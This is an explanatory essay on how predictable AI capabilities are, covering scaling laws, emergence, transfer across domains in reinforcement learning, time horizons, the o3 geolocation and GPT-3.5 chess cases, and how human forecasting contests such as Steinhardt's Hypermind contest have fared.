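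Some tasks also require a model to have a minimum number of layers, the successive stages through which it processes a text. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes one such task, a retrieval problem. Changing the scoring rule will not enable a model with too few layers to solve it.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute many jumps in capability to luck in training. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training hundreds of times at each model size, with different random starting values. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, one of successes and one of failures, even on a continuous measure of error. The proportion of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A developer who trained only one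 model of each size would see a sudden jump at whichever size a run first succeeded.

The same happened with real exam questions. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with half a billion parameters, randomly reset its last layers in 80 ways, and trained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU, most versions scored close to 0%. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 versions scored around the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large consistently reached that level at 10%.

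Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the models were mostly learning to answer in the required format. That is very different from a frontier model learning a difficult skill, and training frontier models dozens of times to check would be far too expensive. Still, if success in training is partly random, a single predicted score can be misleading. If a model has a 30% chance of learning a skill and scoring 60%, and otherwise scores zero, its expected score is 18%, but it will never actually score 18%.

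### Averages and single tasks

Researchers have predicted average performance across many tasks more successfully than performance on individual tasks. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) gives a formula that relates a model's loss to its average performance, and leaves individual tasks to future work. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), David Owen's 2024 study of BIG-Bench found that training compute was enough to predict the aggregate score, but not the scores on individual tasks.

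An average across tasks is easier to predict than a single result, partly because errors on different tasks tend to cancel out. If predictions for 25 tasks each miss by about 10 percentage points and the errors are independent, the prediction for the average will miss by about 10/√25, or 2 points. The accuracy of an aggregate forecast therefore greatly overstates how accurately the same method would predict the result on one task.

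Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at 46 tasks one by one, using existing results. They asked whether scores followed a formula that some researchers had proposed:

score = a × e^(cx) + b,

where x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text, and a, b and c are constants for the task. If the formula holds, results from small models determine the constants, and a forecaster can calculate the score of a larger model from its expected x.

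The trend held closely for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to judge, or improved suddenly. Even if the tasks are typical, the 39% has a standard error of about seven percentage points because the sample is so small.

The 39% excludes tasks on which performance rises in an S-shape, which Lourie and colleagues classify as breakthroughs because such a rise is hard to extrapolate. Epoch AI and Ruan and colleagues both use S-shaped curves to predict results, so a task outside the 39% could still fit their methods well.

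The trend can also change with details that seem unimportant, which is a worse problem for forecasters. Lourie and colleagues compared two groups' results on the same ten tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, one group's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while the other's followed a clean curve. The groups had used different numbers of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models were too similar in quality. On one task, measuring x on computer code instead of ordinary web pages reversed which of two sets of training data appeared better.

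#### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracks where predictability disappears when researchers compute a multiple-choice score. The study used five families of open models and twelve benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the result at each stage of the calculation correlated with training compute.

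Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On a set of school science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The next step divides it by the total probability of all the listed options, and the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to 40%. The share fell further when the researchers gave full credit if the correct option had the highest probability and no credit otherwise.

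Wrong options make multiple-choice scores harder to predict. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the only wrong option 5%. The right answer has two-thirds of the total, so the model gets the question right. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%, so it gets the question wrong even though it has doubled the probability of the right answer. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probability of each wrong option changes.

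The Brier score had smoothed out the jumps in the 2023 study, but it did not solve this problem. Continuous scoring can remove a sudden leap and still leave results only loosely related to compute. These figures overstate how hard it is to predict a benchmark's overall score, because averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the noise.

#### Predicting from other benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues got good results on emergent tasks by starting from models' scores on other benchmarks. They also tried to make the same predictions from training compute, and the errors were much larger. Within a family of models that share a design and training data, each capability follows

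S = θ × log(C) + ν,

where C is training compute. In most families this straight line accounts for over 90% of the variation. But θ and ν differ between families, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. Benchmark scores already reflect that difference.

Their method also used only weaker models to predict how much stronger models would gain from writing out their reasoning on school mathematics problems. Scores on programming tests were especially useful for predicting how well models act as agents. A well-chosen 12 of the 47 weaker models gave nearly as good predictions as the full set, so researchers can repeat such an analysis with fewer models.

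Even so, the success depended on some judgement. For the arithmetic tasks, the usual compute cutoff left too many near-perfect models in the group used to fit the curve, which made the prediction trivial. Ruan and colleagues therefore lowered the cutoff to a quarter of the usual compute. This made the test harder, but they knew the change was needed only because they already had the scores. A forecaster working in advance does not know whether today's models fall before or after the rise in scores.

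*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that earlier methods had not been tried on hard reasoning tasks such as graduate-level science and olympiad programming, which are closer to what people now want to forecast. The paper's method ranks models by how they process expert-written solutions, so it predicts which model will do better but not what each will score.

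Newer methods reduce the error when some results are already available. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones during training. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves. The network also worked on tasks and model families it had not encountered. However, it needs accuracies that a model has already reached, so it can't predict results on a task that has no scores yet.

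*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this research, reports that a model's loss corresponds closely to its capabilities as long as the training data stays the same, even if the size and architecture change. A company can keep the data the same in its own experiments, but outsiders forecasting its next product usually can't rely on this because they don't know what data the company will use. The review adds that errors build up when a model goes through several stages of training, as current models do.

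### Tasks on which larger models do worse

A general trend can also predict improvement on a task where larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) describes a public contest to find such tasks, which produced eleven datasets. In some of the tasks, models tended to repeat a memorised phrase instead of following an instruction, or to answer an easier question instead of the real one. Others had misleading examples in the prompt or required models not to imitate undesirable patterns in their training text.

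*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that these declines reversed in still larger models on six of the eleven tasks. With one worked example added to the prompt, all eleven trends became flat or U-shaped. A forecaster who extended the original downward trends would have been wrong about most of the tasks.

Larger models also do worse than smaller ones on some problems in ordinary benchmarks. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems, which make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the benchmarks tested. On these problems, smaller Llama models scored 48% to 68% and larger ones 41% to 54%. The researchers chose the problems because of this pattern, so the gap is probably larger than it would be in a new test. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which models become less accurate when they spend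 longer thinking.

These results make o3's lead over GPT-5.5 on Goedecke's photographs a little less surprising, but they don't explain it, because OpenAI changed much more than size between the two models.

### A forecast for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues published forecasts of AI agents' scores at the beginning of 2026 on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks). Agents are models that work through a task with tools such as a command line.

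They first compared six methods on 38 existing models and six ordinary benchmarks, repeatedly using older models to predict newer ones. Some methods predicted a score directly from release date or training compute. Others first predicted a measure of general capability, then used it to predict the score. This measure was either the first component from Ruan and colleagues' analysis or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points.

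| Starting point | Direct to score | Through Elo rating | Through first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The date predicted results well because it reflects both growing compute and better methods. An index of general capability also helped, but a typical error of 8 points is still large for predicting whether a model will score 60% or 70%.

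Most of the error seems to remain even when a new model's general capability is known. When the researchers used the model's actual first component, the typical error was 6.8 points, compared with 8.2 when they used a forecast of it. About two-thirds of the squared error therefore remained (46 out of 67), though this is a rough comparison because the 6.8 covers all models and the 8.2 only the best ones. The Elo method gives about the same proportion. Some of the prediction periods were as short as two months, which left little time for the general trend to become inaccurate. Over several years, the trend would probably account for more of the error.

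For the real forecasts, they went from release date to Elo to benchmark score, because Elo ratings were available for nearly every leading model.

| Benchmark | Simple setup | Best public setup |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.73 | No forecast |

The two SWE-bench forecasts differ because of elicitation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% in the best public system known to use it. The model's general capability was the same in both cases, but the results differ by 29 points, more than three times the typical error of the best forecasting method.

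*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, as the last SWE-bench Verified milestone before the forecast date. Anthropic reported that it scored 80.9%, about 6 points below the 87% forecast. The forecast was good by the standards of the earlier tests. A forecast of no progress beyond the 62.2% would have been 19 points too low.

The miss looks larger when measured in time. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best score to rise from 87% in January 2026 to 90% around March. On a logistic curve rising at that rate, 80.9% is about three months behind the forecast. The forecast was too high even though they had warned that it might be too low, because it did not account for the new reasoning models.

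The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it assumed a simple setup and no extra computing while the model answers. Leading models now normally reason at length, so testing a new model with simple tools would not reproduce those conditions.

One well-studied coding benchmark is a favourable case for forecasting because many groups had published scores on it and the best systems were already halfway up the curve. For RE-Bench, where only eight models had scores, the 95% interval for when models would reach the expert baseline ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

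### Different rates in different domains

METR's time horizon compares different kinds of tasks by how long they take people. The original tasks were mostly software and research problems, lasting from one second to 16 hours. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether the same trend holds for other kinds of tasks. In its first results, models' horizons for operating a computer's graphical interface were about a hundred times shorter than for software, mathematics contests or science questions.

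METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* summarises the result across domains as similar exponential growth from different starting levels. If a domain's time horizon is a hundredth of software's and grows at the same rate, it needs 6.6 doublings to reach software's current level. At four to seven months per doubling, that takes two to four years. A forecaster who knew the general growth rate but not the domain's starting level could be wrong by that many years. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

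Later measurements show that the rates differ too. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. The longest horizon rose from about five minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 4.3 hours for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *Think Fast* (2026) measures how well models answer without writing out any reasoning, in a range of domains including software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its estimates for cybersecurity in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

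| Type of task | Doubling time | Growth over a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Project Euler problems | 75 days | 29 times |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 6 times |
| METR's software tasks, as cited in *Think Fast* | 182 days | 4 times |
| Answers without written reasoning | 373 days | 2 times |

These rates cover different periods, so comparisons between them are less precise than they look in the table. The Project Euler figure comes from a line fitted to only seven models spanning less than a year. Using just the first and last would give a doubling time of 62 days.

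The slowest rate in the table comes partly from preventing models from reasoning in writing, as well as from the choice of subjects. *Think Fast* reports that its trend and METR's were close until GPT-4 and diverged afterwards. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a future model will be allowed to reason in writing. The paper also found that growth rates varied by subject, but describes that evidence as noisy.

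Horizons have limits as a common unit. On some of the benchmarks in *Think Fast*, questions that take people longer are barely harder for models, so the calculated horizon is mostly noise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) adds that METR's measure will be hard to extend past the longest available tasks, which take people about 30 hours.

In 2026, AI models improved at cybersecurity tasks faster than the earlier trend predicted. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that their time horizon on these tasks was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the expected growth over a year from about three times to six. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* explains that the February estimate was for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, with a limit on how much text they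 could process. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a new, faster one.

The general index showed no similar change. According to Epoch AI, the ECI of the best models was still rising at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length. At 5 points per doubling of METR's horizon, that rate means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months. This is close to AISI's February estimate for cybersecurity, so the general trend would have predicted roughly the right rate for cybersecurity until the next two models came out.

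GPT-5.5, released a year after o3, was therefore slightly below the general trend and well above the cybersecurity trend, but it did worse than o3 on Goedecke's photographs.

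## Whether gains reach tasks the developer did not train for

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI distinguishes a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives every skill, from a "contingent" world, where a skill improves only when a developer works on it. GPT-5.5's weak results on photographs are easier to explain in the contingent world. The distinction matters most for tasks that no developer is working on, because forecasters have little besides the general trend on which to base a prediction.

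### Why the two worlds look alike

AI gains have spread beyond the trained task in some periods more than in others. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained to predict ordinary web text outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks, although nobody had built them for those tasks individually.

Benchmark scores do not easily tell the two worlds apart. Suppose that in the contingent world a model's score on any task is B + d. Here B is the developer's overall budget of money, data and skill, and d depends on how the developer happened to divide it. If the d's for different tasks are independent, the correlation between any two tasks is

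r = Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(d)).

When B varies 2.7 times as much as d, r is 0.73, which is the median correlation Epoch AI found between pairs of benchmarks. The same formula applies in the deep world, with the underlying ability in place of B and d as whatever is specific to the task.

Psychologists have argued over this ambiguity for more than a century. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, recalls that Charles Spearman explained people's correlated test scores in 1904 by a single general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that overlap between tests could produce the same correlations. If each test draws at random on a fraction q of a large number of independent abilities, two tests will correlate at about q even without a general ability. AI complicates the question further because developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and optimise for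 benchmarks they know about.

In scores from 19 models on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component accounted for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after he subtracted the trend over time. Shared progress over the years therefore doesn't fully explain why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others. The remaining correlation could arise because gains spread to tasks the developer did not train for, or because a rich developer can train for every task and so be ahead of its contemporaries on all of them.

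Krakauer also subtracted the general factor itself, after which seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. This is weak evidence for the contingent world, where a developer who spends more on one skill has less for the others, because the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. With five benchmarks that count about equally towards the general factor, each model's remainders must sum to roughly zero, so the average correlation must be close to −1/4, and Krakauer's was −0.24. Which pairs stay positive might still be informative, but the pattern changed between groups of models. The correlation between competition mathematics and doctoral-level science fell from 0.92 in one group to 0.13 in the next.

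The forecasts for the two worlds differ when a task has had no investment. Let t be the share of a general gain that carries over to such a task, so that t is 1 in the deep world and 0 in the purest contingent world. Suppose models score 27% on a task with slope 1, and general capability then rises by two units. The expected score becomes σ(−1 + 2t).

| Share of the gain that carries over (t) | Expected score |
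|---|---|
| 0 | 27% |
| 0.25 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |

A forecaster who gives the two extremes even odds will get an average of 50%, which neither of them predicts.

A shortage of money would also affect the worlds differently. Burnham expects capabilities to keep improving quite generally in the contingent world, but only while developers can pay for each improvement. Developers already spend heavily on training environments for particular industries, which seems to fit the contingent world, but Burnham points out that they might do this even if the training also generalised very well.

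### Reinforcement learning in one domain, tests in others

Researchers can directly estimate how far gains carry over to other tasks by training a model in one domain and testing it in another. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied 18 open models whose makers had published their reinforcement-learning data. They tested each model, and its version from before that training, on 16 benchmarks covering mathematics, programming, law, medicine, finance and fact-checking. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere.

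Results vary widely between models. One 7-billion-parameter programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about 25 points in both. Across the 18 models, each of the two averages is only about one standard error from zero.

Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment in which they trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, programming, or questions that require specialist knowledge. None improved significantly outside its own domain, and the mathematics and programming models got significantly worse there. The mathematics model gained 3.1 points on mathematics and lost 1.8 on everything else.

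Some gains did transfer to other subjects, though that overall figure doesn't show it. Mathematics training helped with programming but not with law or medicine, and training on specialist knowledge helped with mathematics. The result also depends on the starting model. After the same mathematics training, Llama 3.2 3B gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, both statistically significant.

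One author, Daniel Kang, is probably the same Daniel Kang who argued that OpenAI had trained o3 on geolocation. Poor transfer would support that argument, because a model that can't gain a skill from training on other tasks must have been trained on the task itself.

#### Skills the model already half has

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that how much training transfers depends heavily on the domain tested. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 5,000 problems from one of four domains, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were about an island where some people always lie and the others never do, and the puzzles were of 36 other types. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points.

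| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

On the mathematics test, training on another domain gave, on average, 82% of the gain from training on mathematics. The equivalent figures for the science, puzzle and logic tests, each compared with training on that test's own domain, were 50%, 12% and 11%. So the same method, applied to the same model, gave results close to what we would expect in the deep world for mathematics, and in the contingent world for puzzles and logic.

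Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics in pre-training, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring this knowledge out. Logic and puzzles, they think, were rarer in the data, so the model still had to learn them. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) reports the same pattern in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training on other domains readily improved the models at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pre-training data.

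Much of this apparent transfer could have come from learning to answer in the required form rather than from better reasoning. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would give 25%, but the untrained model scored between 8% and 11%, evidently because it was failing to give usable answers. It scored 20% after training on mathematics and 21.5% after training on logic, both still below guessing.

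*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) separates the two effects better. The researchers trained a model to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, first by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked answers, and then by reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 13% to 55% after the first stage and to 65% after the second, but the original model had scored badly largely because it did not follow the answer format. The original model already used the right format on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where the score went from 83% to 82% and then to 88%. This five-point overall gain is modest, and solving school word problems is not very different from finding counterexamples.

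*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) likewise reports that models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning also did well outside mathematics, while models fine-tuned on worked answers did not. A forecaster would therefore need to know the training method as well as the training data.

#### Agents and images

Results for agents are worse. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four text environments: a web shop, household chores, laboratory experiments, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They started from two versions of the model and ran everything three times.

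Success rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the training environment but fell in 16 of 18 comparisons in other environments. The version that had practised three of the environments beforehand did worse in all twelve of its comparisons outside the training environment, losing about 4 points on average. Part of this loss was forgetting. For example, the preparatory training had only just taught the model to use the shop, and training in another environment undid some of that learning.

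How similar two environments looked did not reliably predict how much performance would fall. The household and laboratory environments look much alike, but the model's success rate on laboratory tasks fell from 18% to 10% after training on chores, and only to 13% after training on Sokoban. Liu and colleagues think that how much information the model has to read at each step and how far ahead it has to plan matter more. They tested the first idea by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the training environments. Performance in the other environments improved in every setting they tried, by 6% to 43% of its previous level.

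The evidence for images is more encouraging, but there is less of it. *Play to Generalize* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on simple visual games improved models' answers to visual mathematics problems, even though the training included no such problems. In *Game-RL* (2025), models trained on one set of games improved by 1.16% to 3.82% on games they had not seen, and also improved on general tests of visual reasoning. Neither result concerns photographs of places, but both make it plausible that some of o3's skill came from other visual training.

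#### Several domains at once

Frontier developers train on many domains together, and the domains can interfere. Yang and colleagues found that a model trained on science scored 38.3% on the science test, but only 25.4% after further training on mathematics. When the mathematics training came first, the model scored 40.8%. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) describes a study in which training on mathematics and puzzles together lowered programming performance by 22.56%, while adding programming to the mixture prevented such collapses. A later round of training might have weakened geolocation in OpenAI's newer models in the same way, but outsiders cannot check this.

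All of these experiments used small models, and most trained on one domain at a time. A forecaster looking at o3 wants to know whether training on many domains helps with one the model wasn't trained on. Small experiments could easily underestimate this effect, because a model that practises only one kind of problem can improve by learning habits that don't help with other kinds.

### What is known about o3's training

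OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025), published the day o3 was released, describes a model trained to reason at length that can crop, zoom and rotate images as it does so. According to OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini outperformed earlier models on every visual task the company tested, with a score of 95.7% on a test of finding small details in images. The post does not mention geolocation or the source of the training images. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new o3 and o4-mini models reason with images and tools* reports that OpenAI had increased the computing power for reinforcement learning by an order of magnitude.

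Zooming in on images can explain at most the small gap on DeepGuessr between the reasoning models and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could not zoom. It could improve geolocation without any training on that task, because a model that can zoom in on details such as a road sign or a distant ridge has more to reason from in any picture.

The rest of the debate took place in comments and on forums. In one exchange, a participant doubted that o3 was much better at anything it had not trained on, and named geolocation as the most likely exception. They thought Kang's rule was overstated, because GeoGuessr is a fairly obscure task and building a training task takes much longer than thinking of one. Another participant guessed that OpenAI had trained o3 on geolocation anyway, using web images that still had their coordinates attached.

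In the spring of 2025 a forum user sent o3 five photographs of landscapes with only the words "This picture was taken". o3 tried to work out where in three of the five cases, and the user concluded from this that OpenAI had trained it on GeoGuessr. A second user got the same three out of five with those words, but none out of five with "Here is a picture". GPT-4o mini, a small model without long reasoning, also tried to locate the picture when given the original wording. People usually follow "This picture was taken" with a place or a date, so a model that had only learned to continue text might do the same. The first user then ran 175 trials on o4-mini, agreed that the wording made a large difference, and added that o3 might have been trying to write a caption.

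| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length and to work on images as it reasons | OpenAI's own description |
| OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning | OpenAI's statement, in The Decoder |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did nearly as well as reasoning models on DeepGuessr | A public table, described in Astral Codex Ten |
| OpenAI trained o3 on photographs with coordinates | A guess, because it would be easy and useful |
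| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had no such training | A guess by Scott Alexander, based on how little later training he expected them to have had |
| Captions in ordinary training data taught the models geolocation | A guess, because such captions are common |

The DeepGuessr scores are the best evidence here, but they bear on a narrower question than the one people have used them to answer. They suggest that o3's extra reinforcement learning was not the main source of the skill. The skill may still have depended on data about places, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could have learned from captions, or from coordinates at some other stage of training. If the small experiments are a guide, transfer works best in cases like this, because plentiful captions would have given o3 much knowledge for general training to bring out.

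### A model that could play chess

An earlier surprise of this kind is easier to judge, because OpenAI later disclosed some of the relevant training data. In September 2023 it released GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. People were astonished that it played chess well. Until that week, according to *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023), developers could get a machine-learning system to play chess well only by designing it for games and training it against itself.

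*Debunking the Chessboard* estimates the model's chess rating at about 1750 Elo, the level of a good amateur, though the model made an illegal move in 16% of its games. The chat version of GPT-3.5 was much less reliable and, more surprisingly, so was GPT-4. The post concludes that training for conversation makes these models worse at chess.

OpenAI's superalignment team later disclosed that GPT-4's pre-training data included chess games, selected for players rated above 1800. It is natural to guess that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection, but the disclosure concerned only GPT-4. If the guess is right, chess was never an example of skill without training data, because OpenAI had selected games for the model to learn from.

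But the disclosure makes GPT-4's results harder to understand, because it was the more capable model and had the data, yet played worse. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, 2024) summarises the blogger Dynomight's explanation that a completion model naturally continues a list of moves with another good move, and that rewriting the problem as a conversation makes the answers much worse. After much work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play at close to the older model's level.

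That explanation is partial, as Willison acknowledges in the title. Rauno notes in *Rauno's Shortform* that the gap between completion and chat models is much smaller in other companies' model families, and also cites tests in which GPT-4 lost many of its games against the older model by proposing illegal moves. Since a single illegal move can lose a game, a model can have considerable chess skill and still have a terrible record.

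A forecaster who knew about the chess data in 2023 could have predicted that some OpenAI model would play chess well, but could not have worked out which one from the data. Judging by general capability, the forecaster would have picked the wrong model.

### A test that could decide the question

Burnham's proposed test compares models' scores on an unusual benchmark with their general capability. The benchmark must be uncontaminated, meaning that developers have not trained on its questions. In the deep world, models with higher general scores should do better on it even though nobody prepared them for it, while in the contingent world the general score should be a poor predictor of the result.

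The first difficulty is finding a task that is unusual for the models and not just for people. The web is full of captioned photographs, and OpenAI had collected chess games, so geolocation and chess were less unusual for the models than they seemed to observers. Burnham also suspects a selection effect, in which benchmarks attract attention because the best models do badly on them. Such a benchmark might be hard because developers have neglected the skill, and if so, it will make the contingent world look more likely than it is. If every model scores near zero, the scores vary too little to follow any trend.

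Progress over time inflates any correlation, so the comparison has to be among models of one generation, which limits the sample. If the true correlation were 0.7, about 14 independent models would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If it were 0.4, the same chance would require 47 models, more than the leading developers release in a generation.

Several existing studies come close to testing this. Zhu hid one benchmark's results from a statistical method and predicted them from results on the other benchmarks, but developers could have trained for the hidden benchmark. The ADeLe Team's predictions for unfamiliar tasks have the same limitation. The reinforcement learning experiments control what the model practises, but they use models far smaller than o3 and do not control the pre-training data.

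In Epoch AI's data, WeirdML, the benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, has a weight of 0.26 on the first component, not far below the highest. This is roughly what we would expect in the deep world. But WeirdML also tests programming, which developers train on heavily, so the contingent world can explain the weight nearly as well.

A developer could run a cleaner test because it can search its own training data. It would pick a task with easily checked answers, keep that task out of a large model's training, and publish the model's score beside the score the general trend predicts. For geolocation, the developer would have to remove place names from the captions of a vast number of photographs and leave out any exercises with coordinates.

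## How people's advance forecasts of specific results have fared

Contests, surveys and panels have recorded people's forecasts of AI results. Participants usually forecast several tasks at once, so their errors can show whether they misjudged AI progress in general or only one task.

### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first set of forecasts with the results.

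| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The MATH and MMLU results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters had expected the best MATH score to pass 50% by 2025, but it did so three years early.

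Other skilled forecasters did no better on MATH. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter, but Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record, thought 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without that limit. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score with a tool that had no such limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had found the Hypermind forecasts surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his research group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

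The size of the forecasting error depended heavily on the date. Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so one day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too high.

#### Separating the two kinds of error

A forecaster's miss on task i can be written as g + eᵢ, where g is an error about general progress, which pushes every forecast in the same direction, and eᵢ is an error about that task alone. The average miss across tasks estimates g, and the scatter around that average shows how large the task-specific errors are. The logistic scale makes misses at different scores comparable:

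miss = ln(result / (1 − result)) − ln(forecast / (1 − forecast)).

On this scale, the forecasters' predictions were off by 1.9 units for MATH and 0.5 for MMLU. Misjudging general capability could explain both errors only if MATH scores responded to capability about four times as strongly as MMLU scores. That is possible, but Minerva had extra training on 26 billion tokens (fragments of words) of mathematical text, which is a good reason to think that much of the MATH error was specific to the task.

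The paper that introduced the MATH benchmark reported that scores rose very slowly with model size. It concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models, according to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence that Kelsey Piper helped write. A forecaster who accepted this could have been right about scale and still failed to predict how soon researchers would find better algorithms.

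The MMLU miss looks more like an error about general progress, because MMLU covers dozens of subjects and it's hard to raise the overall score by training on one of them. But progress on altered images was slower than forecast, so forecasters didn't underestimate progress on every task.

### Better forecasts for 2023

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th. He had been slightly too optimistic about MATH and slightly too pessimistic about MMLU. These errors show no consistent bias, but two results are very little to judge by.

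He had also published his reasons, so he could check whether he had been right by luck. For MATH, he had listed several possible improvements and found it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points. The actual gain was 18 by his count. Most of these improvements happened, but he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He also hadn't considered that the next record-holder might have less mathematical training than Minerva, as it did. For MMLU, he correctly expected the gains to come mainly from larger models and not from anything aimed at the benchmark.

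Hypermind's forecasters mispredicted the MMLU result again. In July 2022, their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two existing models would already give 74.2%. One contest participant thought Hypermind's traders were less well informed, and that seeing the current record on the screen might have pulled their forecasts down.

A year after people had badly underestimated progress on MATH, the well-regarded crowd at Metaculus, another forecasting site, overestimated it. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* lists a median forecast of 76.3% for June 2023, with half of the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The actual result was 69.6%, just below that range.

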